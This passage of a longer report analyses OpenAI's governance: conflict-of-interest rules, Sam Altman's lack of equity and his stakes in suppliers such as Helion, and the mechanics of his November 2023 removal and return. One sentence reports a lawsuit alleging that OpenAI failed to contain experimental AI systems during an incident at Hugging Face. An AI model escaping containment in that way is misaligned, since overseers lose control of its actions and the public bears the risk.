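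Whichever version of the rule applies, excluding directors from a vote can protect the mission only if executives bring the decision to the board. According to Local News Matters, Toner testified that the directors did not know in advance about a GPT-4 release, and later learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

### The conflict policy announced in March 2024

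On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that its board had strengthened the company's conflict-of-interest policy, along with other governance changes after Altman's return. The board was probably revising an existing policy, since the 2016 bylaws already had a section headed "Conflict of Interest Policy". The new board also said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman.

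OpenAI has not published the policy's terms, so the public does not know how the policy defines an interest, who decides whether one is serious enough, or whether a conflicted director must leave the room. It is also unclear whether the policy kept the 2019 exclusion for directors with stakes, replaced it, or left it in the partnership documents.

The best public evidence of how the board now handles conflicts is Altman's testimony. He told the jury in May 2026 that he is recused from any related-party transaction, meaning a deal with a person or business connected to him, and lets the boards of the companies concerned decide (Lopatto, 2026). Such recusals would cover interests in suppliers, which the 2019 rule did not. His testimony does not establish what other directors must do, or how the board treats a decision that benefits all shareholders, including directors who hold shares, at the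 mission's expense. Also in May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for information about his potential conflicts by 22 May.

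## Sam Altman's lack of equity

Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and has sat on the nonprofit's board almost continuously since. No public record shows that he has ever directly owned equity in the business, but he has a small indirect interest in it and holds more than $2 billion of investments in companies that have done business with OpenAI. The 2019 rules counted only stakes in OpenAI LP, so they left out almost all of these holdings.

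### Altman's statements, 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a U.S. Senate subcommittee, "I have no equity in OpenAI." When Senator John Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it." The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, includes the exchange.

That was accurate about direct ownership, but it left out an interest he held through Y Combinator, which he ran until 2019. Five weeks later he discussed his finances at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reports that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator and said he already had "enough money". He took no stake at the outset so that a majority of the board would stay independent of the company.

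Altman explained this further in May 2024 on All-In, a podcast hosted by technology investors. He said that going without equity was nice for his motivation, but that he did so mainly because "our board needed to be a majority of disinterested directors" (Swell AI, *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*). He added that he did not need equity at the time. A June 2024 press report, reproduced by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024), similarly says that he wanted to limit the number of directors with shares.

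This reason fits the minority rule, but the rule probably did not require Altman to go without a stake. The board of March 2019 apparently had two directors with direct stakes and room for a third. Brockman's account also suggests that Altman had a choice. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Brockman, speaking at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, said he had urged Altman to take equity when they were setting up the ownership structure. Brockman probably would not have done so if he thought the rules forbade it. Altman's decision may have been a precaution, since it left room for another director with a stake and made the majority without stakes safer if the board shrank. OpenAI could also have applied a stricter test in private.

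At the May 2026 trial, Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest. Bloomberg Government reports that he also testified to donating $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and then giving early employees "a multiple of that" in equity he held, presumably in other companies, since OpenAI had no shares then. The gifts are evidence that he was willing to spend his own wealth on OpenAI, but the equity also meant that some employees owed part of their wealth to him.

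By autumn 2026 Altman regretted the decision. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview in which he called his lack of equity a "big trust-destroying thing". He had made a similar point on All-In, saying that people found it "deeply unimaginable" that someone might not need more money and that they suspected another motive. At the DealBook Summit he said of Brockman's advice, "I should have listened to Greg."

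### The interest through Y Combinator

OpenAI said on its website in 2023 that Altman's only interest in the company came through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time. Altman described this interest to Vanity Fair as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published a percentage or a dollar value.

An interest in OpenAI that was immaterial to Altman in 2023 might not be immaterial now. A hypothetical 0.01 percent share would have been worth $2.7 million at the June 2023 valuation of $27 billion, and $125 million at the $1.25 trillion valuation given in Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. These figures ignore new share issues, which would have reduced the percentage, and the cap on early investors' returns.

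The 2019 text covered this interest only if indirect stakes counted, and OpenAI never made clear whether they did. The directors could have known about the interest by June 2023 at the latest, since Altman discussed it in public. He is not known to have abstained from any vote because of it.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside partners. Altman was its legal owner until 2024. After press reports about this in February 2024, OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to get started. It said he had not invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. In a securities filing dated 29 March 2024, the fund reported that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners.

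In a podcast interview that May, former director Helen Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund. She said he had kept presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

OpenAI's explanation and Toner's complaint are compatible. Someone can own a fund's management company, and so decide where the money goes, without having a right to the profits. If OpenAI is correct, Altman had this control but did not stand to profit from the fund. Toner's complaint was that the directors did not know about his ownership, and so could not decide for themselves whether it mattered. OpenAI had announced the fund publicly, so the directors presumably knew it existed, but its legal ownership was much less visible.

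The minority rule did not apply to the fund. The fund invested in other companies, so even a right to its profits would not have been a stake in the partnership. There is also no public record of Altman recusing himself from decisions about the fund.

### Altman's and Brockman's outside investments

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the values of the largest holdings as of 31 December 2025. The table includes these, Brockman's known holdings, and Rain AI, a chip startup that Reuters does not mention. None of these holdings was a stake in OpenAI LP, so the 2019 text did not cover them.

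| Interest | Size | What the board knew | Recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman in Helion, fusion energy | About a third, worth $1.65 billion | He disclosed it, according to Zilis | From the decision to proceed and the final terms, according to Altman |
| Altman in Stripe, payments | $633 million | Not public | No record for specific deals |
| Altman in Retro Biosciences, anti-aging drugs | $258 million | Not public | No record for specific deals |
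| Altman in Reddit, social media | Over $600 million in March 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | Public in securities filings before the May 2024 deal | From final approval, but not from the negotiations |
| Altman in Cerebras, chips | $3.2 million | Not public | No record for specific deals |
| Altman in Rain AI, chips | More than $1 million invested | Not public | None known |
| Brockman in Helion | Not public | He disclosed it, according to Zilis | Did not vote on the supply agreement, according to Zilis |
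| Brockman in Cerebras | Not public | Not public | None known |
| Brockman in Altman's family office | $10 million in 2017 | Musk, then a director, knew | None known |

The other four companies on Molo's list were the software maker Lattice, the device maker Humane, the drug developer Formation Bio and an AI software company called Software Applications. Altman testified that he is recused from any related-party transaction. If that is accurate, his recusal would cover all nine companies, but the public can check it only for deals that witnesses described.

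Helion is the most important case because of its size and Altman's years of involvement with both companies. He joined its board as chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, according to GeekWire. In late 2022, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024, the two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the companies were considering a larger deal. He said he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details.

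When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". It therefore did not stop him from suggesting the company or recommending it to the other directors. He also said he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he did that work while chairing Helion. He testified that OpenAI has not bought or received any power from Helion, but a startup can benefit from an agreement long before it delivers anything. Helion has no revenue, but private investors have valued it at $5.4 billion, and a 10 percent rise would add about $165 million to Altman's holding.

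Altman also took part in negotiating the Reddit deal. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading talks on the content partnership, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman replied that the deal arose from mediation after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

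That arrangement has a practical justification, since excluding the person who knows most about a dispute could produce a worse deal. But by the time directors approve the final terms, the negotiator has often settled the price and ruled out the alternatives. The arrangement would have protected OpenAI only if the directors could judge the price without relying on Altman, and no public evidence shows whether they could.

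Altman has much less money at stake in Cerebras than in Helion, though Cerebras involves far more of OpenAI's money. Molo questioned him about OpenAI's $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, a chip maker in which he held a stake worth $3.2 million. If that stake doubled in value, he would gain less than a tenth of one percent of the $4 billion that Forbes estimates he is worth. It still makes sense to disclose the stake, but it gives him a much weaker motive than owning a third of Helion does.

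In 2019, the year of the partnership, OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from the startup Rain AI once they became available, Wired reported in December 2023. Altman had personally invested in Rain. OpenAI is not known to have bought any chips under the letter, and the public does not know whether Altman told the board about his investment. In 2025, he also approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about working with OpenAI on data centers in space, according to GeekWire, which cited The Wall Street Journal. He has a stake in Stoke through his family office, the private firm that manages his investments.

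Brockman also has a share in that family office. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports his testimony that Altman gave him the share in 2017, when it was worth $10 million. Altman mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. Birchall emailed Musk that Altman had compensated Brockman "on the side", and that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

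When Molo asked Brockman if he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." Brockman was a director in 2019 and had an interest in Altman's private investments, which could have made him reluctant to question deals that helped them. This does not prove that he favored Altman in any decision. The minority rule did not cover this kind of tie.

Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI discussed buying the company. According to Local News Matters, Molo went through several deals between OpenAI and companies in which Brockman had an interest, and accused him of a conflict in each. These holdings were small next to his OpenAI stake of almost $30 billion. If OpenAI had overpaid for Cerebras, Brockman would have gained as a Cerebras shareholder and lost as an OpenAI shareholder. Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI, so if it overpaid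 for a company he had invested in, he would have lost almost nothing to offset his gain.

### Would a chief executive without equity put the mission first?

A former OpenAI employee said that Altman had long used his lack of equity as a sign of the company's good intentions, according to Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*. The reasoning behind that claim has four steps:

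1. A chief executive who owns equity becomes richer when the company's value rises.
2. Some decisions that raise the company's value harm its mission, such as releasing a product before it is safe.
3. Altman owns no equity, so he gains nothing personally from those decisions.
4. A person who gains nothing from putting profit first will choose the mission when the two conflict.

OpenAI in effect accepted the first two steps of the argument in 2019, when it limited directors' stakes and votes. The argument is partly right about Altman, because an early release that raised OpenAI's share price by 10% would have added about $3 billion to Brockman's wealth at the 2026 valuation and very little to Altman's.

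The third step fails because a person can profit from a company's decisions without owning it. Altman's outside holdings give him a reason to favor some of OpenAI's business partners over others. This could send a charity's resources to the wrong supplier, though it may not speed up the release of a dangerous model. The House Oversight Committee raised this concern in its 8 May 2026 letter to Altman, which cites Helion. The committee wanted to ensure that money given for charity was not "artificially increasing the market value of other companies" in which a director or executive has an interest.

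Having no equity in OpenAI can make Altman's conflict worse when OpenAI does business with a company he partly owns. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million and each company's value changed by that amount. With a third of Helion, Altman would gain about $33 million on paper and lose almost nothing through OpenAI. If he also owned 7 percent of OpenAI, he would lose $7 million there and still come out $26 million ahead. Equity in OpenAI would weaken his incentive to overpay but not remove it. To remove the conflict, he would have to sell the Helion stake or stay out of the deal. No court or agency has found that OpenAI overpaid any of these companies.

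The fourth step treats money as the only personal reward that could compete with the mission. In June 2023, Altman listed some "selfish" benefits of the job, including having an impact, hearing interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, told The New York Times that one reason Altman might work without equity was that "he likes power". When Vanity Fair asked Altman in 2026 if he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true" than money, and that he also wanted to leave a mark.

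Those rewards depend on OpenAI remaining a leading AI company and on Altman staying in charge of it. He could lose both by stopping work on a dangerous model, even though he would lose little money. Concern for his reputation could also make him more careful, because a disaster would become part of his legacy. It is therefore hard to predict how these motives would affect a given decision. A conflict-of-interest rule can do little about them, because a board can require a director to sell shares but can limit a chief executive's power only by supervising or replacing him.

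Asked on All-In whether the directors had distrusted him because he was pursuing other deals, Altman said that OpenAI would get the equity in any device or chip-making companies it started. That addresses new ventures but not his existing stakes in suppliers, for which he relies on recusal. Under cross-examination about his honesty, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

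Altman also says the mission will still come first when OpenAI has public shareholders. He told Vanity Fair that the nonprofit would still govern the company, and that if missing a profit target made the share price fall, "Then it falls." Without equity, he would lose little money himself, so the original argument has some force in that situation. But large investors and employees with shares would lose a great deal, and they could pressure him to change course.

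### The 2024 proposal to give him a stake

Someone without equity may expect to receive it later, and that expectation can affect their decisions just as owning shares can. According to a June 2024 press report reproduced by Hanson Bridgett, Altman might end up with "a significant equity package" under a new corporate structure, which could also remove the caps on investors' profits. He was then leading a company considering a restructuring that might benefit him personally.

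In September 2024, news organizations reported a plan to give Altman a 7 percent stake in OpenAI, worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation under discussion. Altman denied it at a staff meeting on 26 September. According to NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*, an attendee said he called the reports of a "giant equity stake" "just not true" and added, "There are no current plans here."

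Bret Taylor, the chairman, was more open, saying the board had discussed "whether it would be beneficial to the company and our mission" to pay Altman in equity, but had not discussed specific figures or made any decisions. His statement is consistent with Altman's denial, because directors can consider a grant in principle before there is a plan. It also means Altman had good reason in September 2024 to think he might receive one.

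The pressure came partly from investors. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff at the same meeting that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity. In contrast to the mission argument, investors worried that a leader with no stake would care too little about the company's value. Andy Harrison, the chief executive of the venture firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues, "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest."

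The reported figure was ordinary by the standards of other startups. Jody Thelander, whose firm collects data on pay at private companies, said male founders who had raised more than $90 million typically owned about 6.5 percent. The venture investor Karthee Madasamy noted that Mark Zuckerberg still had 28.2 percent of Facebook when it filed to go public. Altman reportedly told investors that if they did not understand his motivation to reach helpful AGI, they should not be investing.

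The investors' general objection is weak in OpenAI's case because they had agreed to put the mission ahead of their returns. A chief executive who shared their financial interests would have been more likely to side with them when the nonprofit wanted to hold back a profitable product. Tracy Barba, who works on venture capital ethics at Santa Clara University, warned at the time that investors and executives might put financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society.

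The investors had a better case on Altman's outside wealth. If the chief executive has over a billion dollars in a possible supplier and almost nothing in the company he runs, the company's shareholders have reason to worry about the terms of a deal between the two. So does the charity, which now owns part of the company. Giving Altman a modest equity grant and having him sell his holdings in suppliers could have addressed both groups' concerns, but the grant would have given him a direct interest in OpenAI's profits.

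If Altman had received equity, he would have counted toward the 2019 limit on directors with financial stakes. A grant now would not change his status under the 2025 independence requirement, which he already fails because he is an employee. The corporation's compensation committee would probably consider any grant first.

### Altman's interests in late 2026

Altman still had no direct equity when he spoke to Vanity Fair in September 2026, and there is no public sign of a grant since then. At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, he described not taking a stake as a mistake he had not corrected. NDTV Profit puts his salary at about $76,000 a year. A 7 percent stake would be worth about $87 billion at the latest valuation.

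OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus that could confirm Altman's holdings. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he ruled out a listing that year because of safety concerns. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027. Before it can market the shares, it will have to publish a prospectus that discloses executives' pay, directors' shareholdings and any sizable deals in which they have a material interest. The prospectus should reveal more about Helion and the other suppliers, but it may not show the size of the Y Combinator interest, because US securities rules generally count shares as a person's own only if that person can vote or sell them.

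Officials have also asked about Altman's financial interests. On 12 May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before any stock market listing. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The commission declined to comment. Neither it nor the House Oversight Committee has announced any findings about his investments.

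California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a different matter on 16 November. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental AI systems involved in a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

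## What the board could and could not do in November 2023

In June 2023, Altman described the board's power to fire him as a safeguard against the misuse of AI. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). On 17 November, four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, used that power to remove Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman and director. Within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four were giving up their seats.

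### How the directors removed Altman and Brockman

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would "depart as CEO and leave the board" and that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company soon afterward. The announcement covered several legal acts that required different powers under the 2016 bylaws.

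| Act | Power used | What it took on a board of six |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing Altman as chief executive | The board can remove any officer, with or without cause | A majority at a meeting, or all six in writing |
| Removing Altman and Brockman as directors | The members can remove any director, with or without cause | A majority at a meeting, or four signatures |
| Ending Brockman's chairmanship | No clause on a chairman; losing his seat presumably ended it | The same as removing a director |
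| Appointing Murati | The board fills vacant offices | A majority at a meeting, or all directors then in office in writing |

According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the board removed Altman at a virtual meeting on 17 November. But Confino (2023) reports in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Brockman, the chairman, wrote on X that he did not know about the meeting. The bylaws entitled every director to 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, so a vote held without notifying Brockman would have been open to challenge. The board could not act in writing instead, because Altman and Brockman would have had to sign.

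The four directors could avoid both problems by acting first as members:

1. As members, they sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman as directors. This needs no advance notice. They deliver the consent to the corporation's office or its secretary.
2. Altman and Brockman cease to be members as soon as they cease to be directors, which leaves a board of four.
3. The four, now the whole board, sign a unanimous consent that dismisses Altman as chief executive and appoints Murati.

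Under section 228 of the Delaware statute, the four would then owe prompt notice to the members who had not signed. No public document shows that they used written consent, but it fits Brockman's account better than an ordinary board meeting does. It could also explain why sources disagree about the date. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the vote on 16 November, so the four may have decided on Thursday and told Altman on Friday.

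This method depends on OpenAI Inc. having members, though according to its 2015 certificate it has none, and on the 2016 text still being in force. Nobody is known to have challenged the removal in court on either ground. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale, a law firm the next board hired to review the events, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman". That finding concerns his dismissal as chief executive. The summary does not address notice to Brockman or the procedure for removing directors.

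Investors had no vote on the chief executive's dismissal. Microsoft's known approval rights did not cover the choice of chief executive or of the nonprofit's directors. The board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly learned of the dismissal one minute before the public did. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had cited OpenAI's nonprofit governance a week earlier as a reason to trust it more than Meta.

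### Why four votes were enough

The minority rule reserved at least four of the six board seats for directors without a financial stake. If only direct stakes counted, those four were D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Altman. Only the first three were outside directors, which left them one vote short of a majority. In its announcement, OpenAI described most of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors who remained after the vote, but only half of the six in office before it were independent.

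The fourth vote came from Sutskever. In his October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, an unofficial copy on the forum LessWrong). Asked if he had worried, on the day after the firing, about losing his equity, he answered, "I was not concerned." At the trial he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The same share of the company would have been worth roughly $700 million in November 2023, ignoring later share issues and the caps on returns.

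Sutskever voted for a decision that endangered much of his own wealth. The 2019 rules treated a stake as a reason to distrust a director's vote, but the outside directors could not have acted without Sutskever, who had one. The rules helped in another way, since D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no known equity in OpenAI and so could not lose money directly if its value fell.

Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but that it "was not feasible prior". He was waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and several departures in 2023 brought that about. The board began the year with nine directors, so a majority was five. Shivon Zilis's departure in March left seven directors and lowered the majority to four. Will Hurd's departure in July removed a possible vote for Altman, but a majority of the remaining six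 was still four.

Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. One new director would not have changed that number, since a majority of seven is also four. Two would have raised it to five, and if both had supported Altman, the removal would have failed. But electing a director also took four votes, so neither the three outside directors nor the three employees on the board could fill a seat without a vote from the other group.

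Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted by Willison (2023), thought this explained why the seats stayed empty. In Gwern's account, Toner's departure would have given Altman a majority to choose her replacement and then further directors. That is correct if Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, because the three employees would then have been a majority of five. Gwern was inferring the directors' motives from outside, but Sutskever's testimony supports part of the account. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. But the three employees would have needed a fourth vote to force her out.

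Neither 2019 rule required OpenAI to fill empty seats or keep a minimum number of outside directors. The company's control over its chief executive therefore depended partly on which directors happened to resign in 2023.

### A counterfactual: removal as a conflict decision

There is no sign that the board treated Altman's removal as a decision on which investors' interests and the mission might conflict. If it had, the voting exclusion would have barred Brockman and Sutskever, who had direct stakes. Altman had no direct equity, so he could perhaps have voted on his own dismissal, unless another policy barred him. The table assumes that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner vote for removal at a board meeting, and that a director who stays without voting counts as present.

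| Directors at the meeting | Present | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outside directors and Altman | 4 | 3 | Removal passes 3–1 |
| The three outside directors only | 3 | Quorum is 4 | No valid vote |
| All six, with Brockman and Sutskever not voting | 6 | 4 | Removal fails with 3 votes |
| The three outside directors and Sutskever, who does not vote | 4 | 3 | Removal passes 3–0 |

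Altman could have blocked the 3–1 vote by not attending, unless Sutskever had attended to make up the quorum. The bylaws count interested directors toward a quorum when the board votes on certain contracts and transactions, but dismissing an officer is probably not one of these.

The outside directors would again have found it easier to act as members. The bylaws require as many signatures as it would take to carry a vote at a meeting of "all members having a right to vote thereon". If the exclusion had taken away Brockman's and Sutskever's right to vote, four members would have remained, and three signatures would have been enough to remove Altman as a director. The outside directors could then have dismissed him as chief executive at a board meeting, where three of the five remaining directors would have made a quorum.

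On that reading, strictly applying the exclusion would have made the removal easier because the outside directors would not have needed Sutskever's vote, though they would still have needed information from him.

### A counterfactual: investors with ordinary voting shares

If OpenAI had been an ordinary Delaware corporation whose investors and employees elected the board, those shareholders could have replaced the directors who dismissed Altman. They would still not have voted on the dismissal itself, because choosing officers is the board's job. Section 141(k) of the Delaware statute normally lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove directors without cause, and section 228 lets them do so in writing unless the certificate forbids it.

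If votes had followed the reported ownership of OpenAI's main operating company, Microsoft would have had 49 percent. With little more than another 1 percent, it could have removed the four directors, elected others and had them rehire Altman, all over the weekend. If the certificate had required a shareholders' meeting, shareholders would have been entitled to at least ten days' notice under section 222, about twice as long as the real crisis lasted.

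Investors might also have prevented the dismissal. A company like Microsoft would ordinarily expect a board seat in return for $13 billion, and its director would have been entitled to notice of the meeting.

A shareholder vote would have produced a similar result without the directors' involvement. In fact, electing a new director after Altman's removal took three of the four remaining votes, so even with Sutskever on their side, Altman's supporters needed two of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner to agree. This gave the three directors bargaining power, and the final terms were less favorable to Altman than those a shareholder vote could have produced.

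### The pressure from 17 to 22 November

The board became less able to run the business during these days as the people it needed threatened to leave, though its legal position did not weaken.

| Date | Event | Source of the pressure | 2019 rule that addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 17 November | Altman and Brockman reportedly call employees | Personal loyalty | None |
| 17–21 November | Executives threaten to quit | Their control of daily work | None |
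| 18 November | A report says the employee share sale is in jeopardy | Employees' and investors' money | Limits on directors' stakes, but not on employees' |
| By 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and other staff | A way for employees to leave together | None |
| By 20 November | More than 700 of about 750 employees threaten to quit | The possible loss of the workforce | None |
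| By 20 November | Sutskever changes sides | A split among the directors who removed Altman | None |
| 19–21 November | Interim chief executive Emmett Shear threatens to resign | The board's failure to show evidence | None |

According to Local News Matters, McCauley testified in 2026 that the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account was secondhand, so it is weak evidence of the exact words. But the board had given employees little information to weigh against such a message. It had said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but had given no examples.

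In one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The remark is less strange from a charity's director than from an ordinary company's, since in some circumstances closing a dangerous business could serve the charity's mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine such circumstances, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

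The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic that weekend as an alternative to rehiring Altman. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, spoke with the board about combining the companies and taking over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles that he could not identify. One obstacle would have been Microsoft's approval rights, which covered mergers but not the dismissal of a chief executive.

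Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat much more serious. Nadella said he would hire Altman and Brockman and would welcome anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI, so employees no longer had to find new jobs one by one. Microsoft also already had a license to OpenAI's technology, and Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". The offer also weakened the mission-based case for letting OpenAI collapse, because much of the work could have continued at a company with no duty to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

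Microsoft could also have withheld the computing power that OpenAI's systems ran on. Confino calls this its "trump card", and Musk's complaint, excerpted in HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI*, says the nonprofit would have been "effectively incapacitated". There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to do it. Microsoft could put heavy pressure on the directors to bring Altman back, but it could not reinstate him without their votes. The columnist Matt Levine therefore overstated Microsoft's position during the crisis when he argued, as Fortune (2023) reported, that its $13 billion gave it implicit control of OpenAI.

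By Monday evening, more than 700 of about 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. A later count put the share at 95 percent. Many signers had money at risk. The Information had reported on 18 November that Altman's firing jeopardized the planned share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. An employee with 0.01 percent of the company, for example, could have lost the chance to sell a stake worth $8.6 million.

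It is harder to establish how many signed for that reason. Employees could also have trusted Altman, feared for their work, or resented a decision nobody had explained. The 2019 rules kept the three outside directors from having their own money at stake, but could not do the same for employees, whom OpenAI had deliberately paid in equity.

Murati and Sutskever, who had both complained about Altman, also signed the letter. Murati had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in his case against Altman, yet as interim chief executive she pressed the board to bring him back. When Altman texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to CBS News. Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the messages she produced for the trial "mostly confuse her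 own story".

After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors still had a majority on the four-member board. But they had lost the support of the director who had worked most closely with Altman and had written the case against him. Fear for the company is the most likely reason Sutskever changed his mind, since he denied worrying about his equity and opposed letting OpenAI collapse. At the trial he said, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure."

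### The terms of Altman's return

The board replaced Murati on 19 November with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Late on 21 November, already the 22nd on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement to reinstate Altman.

Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner agreed to leave the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft was to receive a nonvoting observer seat.

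Accounts differ on how far Altman dictated these terms. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman at the trial on his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman testified that he came back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Musk's complaint alleges that Altman "handpicked" the new directors. D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman was left off it, which suggests a compromise, though one in which Altman had the stronger position.

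Neither 2019 rule covered how directors chose their successors. Even if none of the new board's three members had a financial stake in OpenAI, they would still have owed their seats to a settlement that the chief executive had helped to shape. Aprill and colleagues judged at the time that Taylor and Summers were "presumably friendlier to Altman" than the directors they replaced. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

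Altman was off the board for less than four months. He rejoined on 8 March 2024 along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Fortune reported that Brockman would also return to the board, but OpenAI's announcement lists only Altman as returning.

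### What the directors knew and how they prepared

The case against Altman was mainly about honesty. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. The bylaws gave every director the right to examine the corporation's books and records, but a director who does not know what to ask for can make little use of that right.

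McCauley described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also testified that as the stakes for AI safety rose, doubts grew about whether the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business. Murati was concerned that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

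When Molo said that these three and Sutskever had accused Altman under oath of lying to or misleading them, Altman disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

Sutskever had set out his own accusations in a 52-page memo, written at the request of one or more of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo. It opened with the claim that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman.

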